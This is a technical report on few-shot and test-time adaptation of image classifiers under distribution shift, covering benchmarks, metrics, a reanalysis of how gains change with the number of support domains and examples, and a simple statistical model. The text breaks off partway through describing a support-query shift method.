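# Few-shot adaptation under distribution shift: how its gains depend on the number of domains and examples, and when it fails

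## What is few-shot adaptation under distribution shift, and how is its success measured?

Few-shot adaptation is the adjustment of a trained model to a new setting using a handful of examples from that setting. Wildlife monitoring is a typical case. Ecologists photograph animals with camera traps, which are triggered by heat or motion, and use image classifiers to identify the animals. A classifier may have learned from hundreds of these cameras and still make more mistakes on photographs from a new one, where the vegetation and light are different. An ecologist then labels a few of the new camera's photographs, and a developer uses them to adjust the model. The measure of success is how much better the model then does on the rest of that camera's photographs.

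Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gathered images from twenty camera traps and found that classifiers trained at a handful of locations did poorly at new ones. A fixed camera always photographs the same background, and a model can learn to rely on that background instead of the animal. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, cites a study of Canadian park images by Schneider and colleagues, whose best model fell from 95.6% accuracy at its training locations to 68.7% at unseen ones.

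### Terms

A domain is a group of data that share one distribution, such as photographs from one camera, tissue images from one hospital, or characters written by one person. *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (2026) formally defines a domain as a joint probability distribution P(X,Y) over inputs X and labels Y. Photographs from two cameras therefore belong to different domains if they show different backgrounds or different animals.

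The source domains are those the model trained on, and the target domain is the new one. The developer adapts the model using a small set of examples called the support set. The adapted model must then classify a separate set of test examples, called queries. A shot is one labelled support example per class, so a "5-way 1-shot" task has five classes and one labelled example of each.

The adaptation gain on a set of queries Q is a subtraction:

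gain = accuracy of the adapted model on Q − accuracy of the unadapted model on Q

The unadapted model is normally one trained on all the source domains together by ordinary minimisation of error. This training is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and the literature also uses "ERM" for the resulting model. In *Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-Trained Networks for Domain Shift*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) tested adaptation on Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of lymph-node tissue with two classes, tumour and no tumour. Their unadapted model scored 70.3% at a new hospital. Adapting it with one labelled image per class, two in total, raised the score by 6.3 points to 76.6%.

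### Three counts

In this field, "more domains" and "more data" can mean more source domains in training, more domains in the support set, or more examples in the support set.

In the iWildCam benchmark from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), the model trains on photographs from 243 cameras, each of which is a source domain. The ecologist with one new camera has one support domain. A robot that adapts to what it has seen in the last hour has several, because it has moved between rooms and in and out of daylight. *Feed-Forward Latent Domain Adaptation* (Bohdal, Li and colleagues, 2022) studied adaptation with several support domains. Each of its test tasks has a support set of 100 unlabelled images, 20 from each of five domains, and all the task's queries come from one of those five.

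The number of support examples also needs a unit, since it can be counted per class, in total or per domain. Baklouti, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *PRiSM*, write the total as K × C for K shots and C classes. Five shots therefore mean 10 images on Camelyon17 and 910 on iWildCam, which has 182 classes. The number per domain is the total divided by the number of support domains, if the split is even. An experimenter who adds support domains therefore can't hold both the total and the number per domain fixed. Either can be a sensible choice to hold fixed, depending on the question. Adding domains at 20 images each makes the support set larger, while adding them at a fixed total of 100 leaves fewer images from each.

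Papers differ even in what they mean by "shot". Zhang and colleagues use k to mean the total number of labelled images in segmentation, where the model labels every pixel, but not in classification. Baklouti and colleagues argue that real support sets are seldom balanced. Their benchmark keeps the total at K times the number of classes present but randomly divides the examples unevenly among them, so a class in a "16-shot" task may have only one example.

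Researchers count domains differently, even in the same dataset. Koh and colleagues treat each of iWildCam's 323 cameras as a domain, which is a practical convention. Zhang and colleagues list the dataset as having two domains, evidently the training cameras and the test cameras. If they drew one photograph per species at random from the test cameras, their support set probably spans many cameras, so it has many support domains by the definitions above, although they count one. Bohdal and colleagues would divide the data more finely. They point out that one camera takes photographs on both sunny days and snowy nights, and that a photograph from a neighbouring camera at the same hour may be more useful than one from the same camera in different weather.

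### Four settings

What a developer can obtain from the target domain at test time separates four lines of research.

In domain generalisation, the model trains on several source domains and must classify images from an unseen one without adapting to it.

In test-time adaptation, the model receives unlabelled target inputs, typically in batches of about 128 according to Zhang and colleagues. It can use them, for example, to re-estimate the average and spread of its internal features or to make its predictions more confident. Koh and colleagues consider this different only in degree from the older field of unsupervised domain adaptation, which assumes a large unlabelled target set and enough computing power to train a separate model for each target.

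The ecologist's problem is an example of few-shot adaptation with known classes. In *Few-shot Adaptation to Distribution Shifts By Mixing Source and Target Embeddings*, Xue, Payani and colleagues (2023) formally define this setting as having a large labelled source dataset, a far smaller labelled target dataset with the same classes, and a test on held-out target data. They adapt with 2 to 32 target examples per class. Their method also uses the source data during adaptation. Zhang and colleagues instead allow only the trained model and the support set, partly because the source data may be private.

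Cross-domain few-shot learning changes the classes along with the domain. *When Semantics Saturate or Emerge* (2026) follows the usual protocol, with satellite scenes, diseased crops, skin lesions and chest X-rays as target domains. Each task has five classes, with one or five labelled images and 15 query images per class. An ordinary classifier has no output for classes it never saw, so the only baseline before adaptation is the 20% accuracy expected from guessing. Models such as CLIP, which are trained on images paired with text, can match an image to a class name without any labelled examples, so their "zero-shot" accuracy can serve as the baseline.

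In-context learning is adaptation by placing examples in a model's prompt, with no change to its weights.

Titles don't reliably show which setting a paper studies. In *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Chi, Gu and colleagues, 2025), "few-shot" means a few unlabelled images, so the paper belongs with test-time adaptation. *Bridging Few-Shot Learning and Adaptation* (Bennequin, Bouvier and colleagues, 2021) studies support and query sets from different domains, so it calls the support set's domain the "source" and the queries' domain the "target". For example, the support images may be grainy and the queries low in contrast. In this report, "source" always refers to training.

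### What can shift

Koh and colleagues describe a dataset as a weighted mixture of domains, q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + …, where each P is one domain's distribution and each q is that domain's share of the data. A shift can introduce a domain that was not in the training data, such as data from a new camera, or it can keep the same domains and change their weights. Four kinds of change matter for adaptation.

Inputs can change in appearance while the classes stay the same. In Camelyon17, the main source of variation is differences in how hospitals stain tissue. Koh and colleagues' model scored 93.2% on tissue from its training hospitals and 70.3% on tissue from a new one. To check whether the new hospital's tissue was simply harder to read, they moved one of its ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so a good part of the drop came from the shift.

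Class frequencies can change. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, examined 546 camera traps and found that the two most common classes make up about 71% of a camera's images on average. The class mix also changes over time. They measure this by adding up the absolute differences in each class's share between one period and the next, then averaging these sums over all pairs of consecutive periods. The result is 0.12 for one camera and 0.77 for another. Half of this value is the average share of images that would have to change class for one period to match the next, which is about 39% at the second camera.

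A classifier that relies on a misleading cue can do worse when group frequencies change. Koh and colleagues include CivilComments, a dataset of online comments in which the task is to detect toxic ones. Classifiers can learn to associate toxicity with mentions of certain demographic groups. This association helps on data where it holds, as in the training set, but it makes classifiers more likely to label harmless comments about those groups as toxic, and such comments may make up a larger share of the data after deployment.

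The meaning of the labels can change too. Camera traps shoot in bursts, and some ecologists label every frame of a burst with the animal that triggered it, even frames the animal has already left. Others label frame by frame and mark those frames "empty". Koh and colleagues treat this inconsistency as noise that is equally present in old and new cameras. It would be a shift if everyone who labelled the training data used one method and the person labelling the new camera's photographs used the other. A few labelled photographs might reveal this shift, but unlabelled ones could not, because the photographs themselves would look the same.

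A new camera usually brings several of these changes together, which makes it hard to say afterwards which of them the support set corrected.

### Five datasets

The studies of adaptation return to a small number of benchmarks.

| Dataset | Task | Domains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| iWildCam | Name the species in a camera-trap photograph, or "empty" (182 classes) | 323 cameras: 243 for training, 48 for testing, 32 for validation |
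| Camelyon17 | Tumour or no tumour in a small patch of tissue | 5 Dutch hospitals: 3 for training, 1 for testing, 1 for validation |
| FMoW | Name the building or land use in a satellite image (62 classes) | Years and world regions; training images date from before 2013, test images from 2016 or later |
| PACS | Name the object in a picture (7 classes) | 4 styles: photograph, art, cartoon, sketch |
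| CIFAR-C | Name the object in a very small photograph (10 classes) | About 95: 19 artificial corruptions, such as blur or snow, at 5 strengths |

Koh and colleagues warn that robustness to constructed shifts, such as those in PACS and CIFAR-C, may not carry over to real-world shifts. Constructed datasets are better for controlled experiments because the experimenter knows exactly what changed, but they are weaker evidence of how a model will perform in a setting such as a hospital or a forest.

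### Measures

Average accuracy is the share of queries that the model classifies correctly. It is a good measure for Camelyon17, where half of the patches contain tumour. On camera-trap photographs, it overstates the performance of a model that recognises only the common classes. If 90 of 100 photographs are empty and 10 show an ocelot, a model that always answers "empty" is 90% accurate.

Macro F1 corrects for this. For each class, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of that class's images that the model labels correctly. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and macro F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the classes. The model that always answers "empty" has an F1 of 0.95 for empty frames and 0 for ocelots, so its macro F1 is 0.47. Koh and colleagues chose macro F1 for iWildCam because rare species are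 often the ones ecologists most need to track. The choice of measure affects how methods compare. On new cameras, ordinary training and Group DRO, a method that concentrates on whichever domain has the highest loss, had similar average accuracy (71.6% and 72.7%), but their macro F1 was 31.0 and 23.9 on a scale of 100.

Averages over tasks can hide failures on particular ones, so Koh and colleagues report accuracy on FMoW for the worst region. Their model was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. With thousands of small test tasks, the lowest accuracy on any single task is uninformative because it can easily be zero. Bohdal and colleagues therefore use worst-decile accuracy, the mean accuracy over the lowest-scoring 10% of tasks. On CIFAR-C, their unadapted model averaged 68.6% over all tasks and 44.3% in the worst decile, though some of that gap is due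 to chance because each task has only 20 queries. Read literally, the definition also allows the worst tasks to differ between methods, so a rise in worst-decile accuracy after adaptation does not show that the tasks that were worst before have improved.

Whatever the measure, the gain from adaptation has to be calculated relative to the unadapted model. Jeon and colleagues started with BioCLIP 2, a model trained on biological images and text, and repeatedly fine-tuned it at 20 camera traps on all the labels gathered so far at each site. Plain fine-tuning averaged 53.2% on the next period's images. A method that corrected for unequal class frequencies and trained only a small set of added weights averaged 82.2%, 29 points higher. But BioCLIP 2 scored 75.8% without any fine-tuning, so the second method improved on the original model by only 6.4 points, and plain fine-tuning made it 22.6 points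 worse.

A fair measure of a gain also counts the labels used to choose a method's settings. Baklouti and colleagues note that some few-shot methods use settings chosen on large labelled validation sets, or even on the test set, so their results depend on far more labels than the shot number suggests. Xue and colleagues show that a developer can choose settings reasonably well by cross-validation on the few target examples alone.

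Gains should be reported with starting accuracy, because a model that starts lower has more room to improve. Zhang and colleagues adapted two models to the sketches in PACS with ten shots. The model with ordinary training rose from 67.0% to 79.4%, a gain of 12.4 points. The model trained with MixStyle, a domain-generalisation method that blends image styles during training, rose from 73.8% to 83.0%, a gain of 9.2 points. Ranking the two by gain alone would favour the ordinarily trained model, even though it was less accurate after adaptation.

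## What happens when the support set spans more domains or holds more examples?

Bohdal and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on this question. They trained each method on tasks with 100 support images from five domains, then tested it with support sets from 1 to 20 domains and with support sets of 10 to 500 images. None of the support images had labels, so this is a study of test-time adaptation, and its results may not apply to labelled examples. Their best method gained almost as much with 20 domains as with one. Its gain grew with the size of the support set, but was nearly as large with 100 images as with 500.

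### The task and the methods

Bohdal and colleagues considered devices, such as robots, that store recent images but can't run backpropagation, the calculation that trains neural networks. Such a device can only pass images forward through its model, and it has no record of which domain each stored image comes from.

They varied the support set on CIFAR-C, where each domain is one corruption at one strength. They used the domain split from *Adaptive Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Marklund and colleagues, 2020), which has 56 domains for training, 17 for validation and 22 for testing. Of the 22 test domains, 20 come from four corruptions that never appear in training (impulse noise, motion blur, fog and elastic distortion), each at five strengths. In the standard task, 20 of the 100 support images come from the same domain as the queries.

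Their method, CXDA, uses cross-attention, a way of letting one image draw on others in proportion to how well they match it. It classifies a query in five steps:

1. A feature extractor turns the query and every support image into vectors of C numbers each.
2. Learned matrices project these vectors to half their length. The query's vector becomes q. Each support image's vector becomes two shorter ones, a key k for matching and a value v for the information it passes on.
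3. The method multiplies q by every key and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1: A = softmax(qkᵀ / √(C/h)). Here h is 8, the number of copies of this calculation that run in parallel.
4. It averages the values using these weights, projects the result back to length C and adds it to the query's own vector.
5. The classifier labels the query from the adjusted vector.

A support image with a weight near zero has almost no effect on the prediction, so the method can ignore images that don't help. It learns the weighting during training. Each training step builds a task of the standard shape from the training domains, measures the error on 20 labelled queries, then updates the extractor, the classifier and the attention matrices together to reduce it. The attention matrices never receive a domain label. CXDA also updates the model's batch-normalisation statistics, and that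 update alone is one of the baselines.

Bohdal and colleagues compared it with five main baselines:

- ERM ignores the support set.
- The batch-norm update changes how the network rescales its internal features. The network normally subtracts an average and divides by a spread that it stored during training. This baseline recalculates both from the support set.
- The context network (CML, for contextual meta-learning) summarises each support image, averages the summaries with equal weight and passes the average to the classifier along with the query.
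- Entropy minimisation (FT-EM) takes ten training steps that make the model's predictions on the support set more confident.
- Infomax (FT-IM) also takes ten steps towards confident predictions, but it rewards the model for spreading them over the classes.

The two fine-tuning baselines need backpropagation and return to the original weights after every task. On CIFAR-C, entropy minimisation took 387 milliseconds per task, compared with 20.5 for CXDA and 15.7 for ERM.

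The next table gives ERM's score on four datasets and each method's gain over it, in points. FEMNIST is a collection of handwritten characters in which each writer is a domain. TinyImageNet-C is a harder counterpart of CIFAR-C.

| Method | FEMNIST | CIFAR-C | TinyImageNet-C | iWildCam (macro F1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM score | 77.2 | 68.6 | 26.4 | 38.7 |
| CXDA | +1.1 | +3.4 | +2.2 | +4.8 |
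| Batch-norm update | +0.8 | +0.7 | +1.3 | +3.8 |
| CML | −1.2 | +0.9 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| FT-EM | +0.4 | +0.6 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| FT-IM | +0.3 | +0.9 | −1.8 | 0.0 |

Since CXDA includes a batch-norm update, the difference between those two rows roughly estimates what attention adds. That difference is 2.7 points on CIFAR-C but only 1.0 on iWildCam, where most of the gain seems to come from the batch-norm update. Bohdal and colleagues also tested three published methods for unlabelled or changing domains. All three scored below CXDA on every dataset, although they were designed for other settings.

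These gains are small compared with others on the same kind of data. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), which tests one corruption at a time, entropy minimisation gained 4.0 points at the mildest strength and 24.9 at the strongest. One likely reason for the smaller gains here is that Bohdal and colleagues' ERM model had already trained on 56 corrupted domains. That can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang, Marklund and colleagues used the same 56 training domains and their batch-norm update raised accuracy from 69.8% to 79.4%. They used a 50-layer network and recalculated the averages from the test images, while Bohdal and colleagues used a network with three convolutional layers and a separate support set. The results below may therefore be a poor guide to how much a larger network would gain.

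### More support domains

These are the gains in average accuracy on CIFAR-C as the number of support domains rises:

| Support domains | CXDA | Batch-norm update | CML | FT-EM | FT-IM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

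Bohdal and colleagues conclude that adaptation works best with fewer domains, as they expected. The averages only weakly support this. CXDA's gain falls by 0.2 points and the batch-norm update's by 0.4, while the gains of CML and entropy minimisation rise. The accuracies used to calculate these gains have standard errors of 0.2 to 0.6 points over three training runs. Even ignoring those errors, CXDA's fall before rounding could be anywhere between zero and 0.4 points.

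CML's rise probably comes more from its training than from any benefit of mixed data. It was trained on averages over five domains, so an average over a single domain is unlike its training inputs. A test by Zhang, Marklund and colleagues, who introduced CML, supports this explanation. CML reached 79.2% on single-domain test batches when it was trained on batches from one domain at a time, but only 68.2% when it was trained on mixed batches, below ERM's 69.8%.

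Other experiments show larger losses from mixing. In *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery*, Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested batches of 64 images that contained 6, 9, 12 or 15 corruptions at full strength. Each batch served as both support set and queries. The batch-norm update raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 11.0, 8.4, 7.9 and 4.6 points, respectively. The added corruptions were easier, however, since the unadapted model's accuracy also rose, from 46.6% to 57.4%, which left less room for improvement. Even allowing for this, the update helped less with more corruptions, removing 21% of the unadapted model's errors with six and 11% with fifteen.

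On ImageNet-C, a version with 1,000 classes, the same update lowered accuracy by 6.9 to 8.8 points at every number of mixed corruptions. With all fifteen mixed, the adapted model scored 18.7%, compared with 25.6% for the unadapted model. When Jiang and colleagues gave it one corruption at a time, the adapted model scored 28.0%. The drop was already present with six mixed corruptions and did not grow as they added more.

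Entropy minimisation can lose even more when domains are mixed. In *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), adapting a 50-layer network to each ImageNet-C corruption separately raised accuracy from 39.8% to 59.0% at medium strength. Mixing fifteen corruptions in batches of the same size removed almost all of that gain, leaving accuracy at 40.7%. At full strength, separate adaptation raised accuracy from 18.0% to 42.6%, while mixed adaptation lowered it to 2.3%.

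Unlike in Bohdal and colleagues' experiment, a single adapted model in these tests had to serve queries from all the corruptions at once, and different corruptions call for somewhat different changes to the model. *MoETTA* (2025) measured an average cosine similarity of 0.69 between these changes on ImageNet-C, where 1 would mean that they all point the same way. In *Adapt in the Wild*, the updates also accumulated from batch to batch, whereas Bohdal and colleagues reset the model after each task. CXDA also gives every query its own weighting of the support images, which may be why mixing domains reduces its performance so little.

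### More support examples

In the tests of support-set size, the support images came from five domains and the average gains on CIFAR-C were as follows:

| Support images | CXDA | Batch-norm update | CML | FT-EM | FT-IM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
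| 200 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 500 | 3.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

CXDA needs the most images to reach its full gain. Going from 10 to 20 images adds 1.3 points, while going from 100 to 500 adds 0.2. The batch-norm update gains as much with 10 images as with 500. It estimates only an average and a spread for each internal feature, and every position in an image contributes a measurement. In the first layer, 10 images of 32 × 32 pixels give 10,240 measurements per feature, although neighbouring measurements are similar.

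Zhang, Marklund and colleagues also found that accuracy levelled off early when they showed their models unlabelled test images one at a time. It came close to its final level within 10 images on rotated digits and within 25 on TinyImageNet-C, even though the models had trained with batches of 50.

When a batch mixes many domains, accuracy can level off at a larger batch size. In *Adapt in the Wild*, the accuracy of entropy minimisation on the medium-strength mixture rose from 20.1% with batches of 32 to 49.1% with batches of 256, then levelled off. A mixed batch of 1,024 holds about 68 images of each corruption, slightly more than the 64 in the single-corruption batches. The extra images did not make up for the mixing, as accuracy was 47.8%, against 59.0% when adapting to each corruption separately. The comparison is not quite fair, because larger batches meant fewer updates at the same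 learning rate.

#### Do images from other domains help?

Bohdal and colleagues apparently kept the total at 100 images when they varied the number of domains. If so, the images from the query's own domain fell from 100 with one support domain to five with twenty. That makes it possible to combine their two experiments and ask what images from other domains contribute to CXDA:

| Images from the query's domain | Images from other domains | CXDA gain |
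| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 16 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 95 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 400 | 3.6 |

When the support set has only four or five images from the query's domain, about 80 more from other domains come with a gain of 1.1 points, but when it has 100, another 400 add almost nothing. Images from other domains can therefore largely make up for missing images from the query's domain. CXDA was trained on sets of 100 images, so it may handle a set of 20 badly, which could account for part of the 1.1 points.

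CIFAR-C probably helps here because it counts light fog and heavy fog as two domains, even though a support image with one may be useful for a query with the other. If the sampler picks five of the 22 test domains at random, the support set includes the query's corruption at another strength in about 55% of tasks. With 20 of the 22 domains, it includes nearly every strength of that corruption. Data from different hospitals or cameras might have fewer domains this similar to each other.

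### Why the worst-decile figures mislead

Bohdal and colleagues also report worst-decile accuracy, but it is poor evidence that mixed support sets do serious damage, because it also falls for ERM, which doesn't use the support set. As the number of support domains rises from 1 to 20, worst-decile accuracy falls from 62.7% to 33.2% for CXDA and from 58.3% to 29.4% for ERM. Adaptation can't explain ERM's fall, or its rise from 0.1% to 50.2% as the support set grows from 10 images to 500.

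The likely cause is a change in the number of queries per task. The standard task has 20 support images per domain and 20 queries. If the two numbers always match, a support set of 10 images from five domains comes with two queries, and one of 100 images from 20 domains comes with five. With so few queries, some tasks will have very low accuracy by chance. This is an inference, because Bohdal and colleagues don't mention such a change, but readers can check it against their figures.

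Suppose every query has the same 68.6% chance of being right. The probability of k correct answers out of n is then given by the binomial formula:

P(k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × 0.686ᵏ × 0.314ⁿ⁻ᵏ

With two queries, the model gets both wrong in 0.314² = 9.9% of tasks, so almost all of the worst decile scores zero and its mean is 0.7%. With four queries, 1.0% of tasks score zero and 8.5% score 25%. The other 0.5% in the worst decile score 50%, so the decile's mean is 24%. The next table compares this calculation with ERM's reported figures.

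| Queries per task (inferred) | Expected from chance alone | ERM, support size varied | ERM, support domains varied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1% | 0.1% (10 images) | |
| 4 | 24% | 21.7% (20 images) | |
| 5 | 32% | | 29.4% (20 domains) |
| 10 | 43% | 38.2% (50 images) | 37.9% (10 domains) |
| 20 | 50% | 44.3% (100 images) | 44.3% (5 domains) |
| 40 | 55% | 48.2% (200 images) | |
| 50 | 57% | | 54.2% (2 domains) |
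| 100 | 60% | 50.2% (500 images) | 58.3% (1 domain) |

Chance accounts for most of the pattern. The reported figures should be somewhat lower than the calculated ones, because some corruptions are harder than others. With a standard deviation of about 9.5 points between domains, the calculation comes within half a point of the reported figures for support sets of 50 to 500 images.

The results for one and two support domains fit less well. With 100 queries per task, ERM's worst-decile accuracy should be the same whether the support set is 100 images from one domain or 500 from five, but it was 58.3% in the first case and 50.2% in the second. Something else must have differed between those runs.

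Comparing methods within the same test condition is safer, because they presumably faced the same number of queries. CXDA's worst-decile advantage over ERM is 4.4 points with one support domain, 5.1 with five or ten, and 3.8 with twenty, so it does not decline steadily. Even this comparison becomes less informative with fewer queries, because more of the tasks in the worst decile are then there by chance rather than because they are hard.

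### Losses on hard tasks

With one support domain, entropy minimisation is 0.3 points above ERM on average but 8.9 points below it in the worst decile (49.4% against 58.3%), so the other 90% of tasks must gain about 1.3 points on average. Infomax similarly gains 1.1 points on average but loses 5.2 in the worst decile. The batch-norm update and CXDA improve both measures. Entropy minimisation is risky on hard tasks because it can make a model more confident in wrong predictions.

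The loss shrinks to 5.2 points with two support domains and becomes a gain of 0.6 with five. Mixing domains may protect hard tasks, since updates from a varied support set are less likely to reinforce one domain's errors. But having fewer queries could also hide the damage. The test with 500 images from five domains helps separate these explanations, because it has as many images from the query's domain as the one-domain test and, if the reading above is right, as many queries. Entropy minimisation gains 0.6 points in its worst decile there, which favours the first explanation. This is weak evidence, though, because ERM's scores in the two tests should match but don't.

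### Choosing which images to use

Ignoring images from other domains should help if they are mostly a distraction. Bohdal and colleagues tested this by replacing CXDA's learned attention weights with weights set by hand from the true domain labels. Macro F1 on iWildCam rose from 43.5 to 52.0, and FEMNIST improved by 1.1 points. TinyImageNet-C did not change, and accuracy on CIFAR-C fell from 72.0% to 69.8%.

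The paper interprets the CIFAR-C result as a sign that automatic selection can beat human domain labels. But its change both excluded the other domains and stopped the model from favouring some images over others within the right domain. In the one-domain test, CXDA kept its learned weights and still scored 72.2% without images from other domains. This suggests that the second effect matters, although CXDA also had 100 images from the right domain in that test instead of 20.

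The large improvement on iWildCam may come from the species each camera photographs as well as from its background. A camera tends to photograph the same few species, so its other images indicate which species to expect. The learned weights favoured images from the query's own camera but also put substantial weight on images from other cameras. Bohdal and colleagues see this as useful transfer between locations. However, the hand-set weights did 8.5 points better, so much of the weight on other cameras probably hurt performance.

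Most deployed systems won't have reliable domain labels, so later methods also select images by similarity. Jiang and colleagues group images with similar internal features at each layer, then rescale each group using its own average and spread, blended with those from training. On the mixture of fifteen corruptions in ImageNet-C, their method scored 29.2%, compared with 18.7% for recalculating the average and spread over the whole batch. Blending accounts for some of the improvement, since a method that blends without grouping scored 21.9%.

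*Ramen* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds a separate support set for every query. It stores recent test images under the class that CLIP predicts for them. When a query arrives, the method retrieves the most similar images from every class, uses them for a step of entropy minimisation, classifies the query and resets the model. To save time, it stores and reuses each image's contribution to the update. Unlike CXDA, it needs no training on many domains, because it judges similarity using CLIP's existing features. Taking the same number of images from every class keeps the update from pushing the model towards whichever class it has predicted most often.

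## Why would a more mixed support set help less?

When a support set of fixed size covers more domains, the adapted model must rely on a smaller, noisier sample of the query's domain or on examples from other domains, which may mislead it. A simple statistical model illustrates how these two problems interact, though adapting a neural network involves much more than estimating one number.

### A random-effects model

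Suppose adapting to a domain means estimating a single number, such as the typical brightness of one camera's photographs. The developer already knows the average of this number over all domains. Each domain's number differs from that average by an independent random offset with variance t². Each example shows its domain's number with added noise of variance s². The support set has m examples, split equally over K domains, and the query comes from one of those domains.

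The unadapted model uses the known average, so its expected squared error is t². The gain from adaptation is t² minus its expected squared error after adapting.

One option is to pool all m examples and use their mean. That mean contains only 1/K of the offset of the query's domain, and the missing part contributes t²(1 − 1/K)² to the error. The K − 1 other offsets contribute t²(K − 1)/K². Together these come to t²(1 − 1/K), and noise adds s²/m, so:

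gain from pooling = t² − t²(1 − 1/K) − s²/m = t²/K − s²/m

Another option is to use only the m/K examples from the query's own domain. Other domains then cause no error, but the noise term is K times as large:

gain from the own-domain mean = t² − s²K/m

This is exactly K times the gain from pooling, so both turn negative when K exceeds m·t²/s², which means each domain has fewer than s²/t² examples.

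A more cautious method moves only a fraction w of the way from the known average to the own-domain mean. Its expected error is (1 − w)²t² + w²s²K/m, which is lowest when w = t²/(t² + s²K/m). With that fraction:

gain from weighting = t⁴/(t² + s²K/m)

This gain is never negative, because the method adapts less when it has fewer examples. The next table gives the three gains for t² = 1, s² = 10 and m = 100.

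| Support domains (K) | Pooling | Own-domain mean | Weighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 20 | −0.05 | −1.00 | 0.33 |

All the gains shrink as the number of domains grows. Below ten domains, ignoring the other domains works better than pooling examples across domains. Above ten, the own-domain mean is computed from so few examples that pooling does less harm.

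More examples help, but only up to a limit. With five domains, the same formulas give:

| Support examples (m) | Pooling | Own-domain mean | Weighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | −0.80 | −4.00 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 500 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Pooling levels off at t²/K, since extra examples reduce the noise but not the influence of the other domains.

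The breaking point depends on holding the total number of examples fixed. If every domain contributes n examples, the own-domain and weighted gains don't depend on K. The gain from pooling becomes (t² − s²/n)/K, which shrinks as K grows but never changes sign. Experiments that hold different counts fixed could therefore produce very different curves.

### Similar results in federated learning

In federated learning, hospitals or phones train a model together without sharing their data. Each participant faces a similar choice between its own few examples and the larger, less relevant collection.

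In *Optimal Model Averaging*, Grimberg, Hartley and colleagues (2021) studied a participant that mixes its own mean with another estimate. They proved that the best weight on the other estimate is e₀/(e₀ + e₁), where e₀ is the expected squared error of the participant's own mean and e₁ is that of the other estimate. If the other estimate is the known average, e₀ is s²K/m and e₁ averages t² over domains, which gives the weighting formula above.

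They also showed that mixing does worse than the participant's own mean if the weight on the other estimate is more than twice the best weight. The same algebra applies in reverse to a model that starts from the known average and moves towards the support set. With 20 domains in the first table, the best w is 1/3, so any w above 2/3 is worse than not adapting. The guarantee against losses therefore requires reasonable estimates of t² and s². Grimberg and colleagues note that such quantities are usually unknown, and *Personalized Federated Learning with Multiple Known Clusters* (2022) leaves open how to tune such a weight efficiently in a federated setting.

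A similar breaking point appears in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), which compares training one shared model with training a separate model for each participant. When participants have similar amounts of data, one of these two always achieves the best possible worst-case error, up to a constant factor. The shared model is better until the variation between participants reaches about the number of participants divided by the total number of examples. In the notation above, that is t² ≈ K/m, which matches the breaking point t² = s²K/m apart from the noise variance. The theorem assumes smooth, strongly convex loss functions, which excludes deep networks.

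### What the model leaves out

The least realistic assumption is probably that the offsets are independent. Some domains overlap, as light and heavy fog do, and a set of new cameras may all differ from the training cameras in the same way. If the offsets also have a shared part with variance c², the gain from pooling becomes c² + t²/K − s²/m, and the c² term doesn't shrink as K grows. A large shared part could explain why CXDA gained almost as much on CIFAR-C with 20 support domains as with one.

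The developer may also not know the average over domains well, especially if the model trained on only a few domains. Examples from other domains then help estimate that average, even if they provide no information specific to the query's domain.

The model also can't predict accuracy gains in percentage points, because it describes squared error, and a classifier's accuracy changes only when an adjustment is large enough to change a prediction.

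In a 1-shot support set drawn from several domains, each class's only example may come from a different domain, so domain is confounded with label. A classifier could then assign a foggy query to whichever class had the foggy example.

### Support and queries from different domains

The calculations so far assume that the support set includes the query's domain. Bennequin and colleagues studied support-query shift, in which it doesn't. *Few-Shot Learning via Embedding Adaptation with Set-to-Set Functions* (2018) had earlier tested such a shift, with sketches or clipart as support and photographs as queries.

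In Bennequin and colleagues' benchmark, each test task has one or five labelled images per class from one domain and queries from another. Neither domain and none of the classes appeared in training. In two of the datasets, made from CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet (images of everyday objects and animals), the domains are artificial corruptions, while in FEMNIST they are individual writers.

Their main baseline is a prototypical network (ProtoNet). It averages the feature vectors of each class's support images into a prototype, then assigns each query to the class with the nearest prototype. A shift can move the queries so far that the nearest prototype is often the wrong one.

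Their own method, Transported Prototypes, moves the support vectors to where the queries are:

1. It measures the squared distance from every support vector to every query vector.
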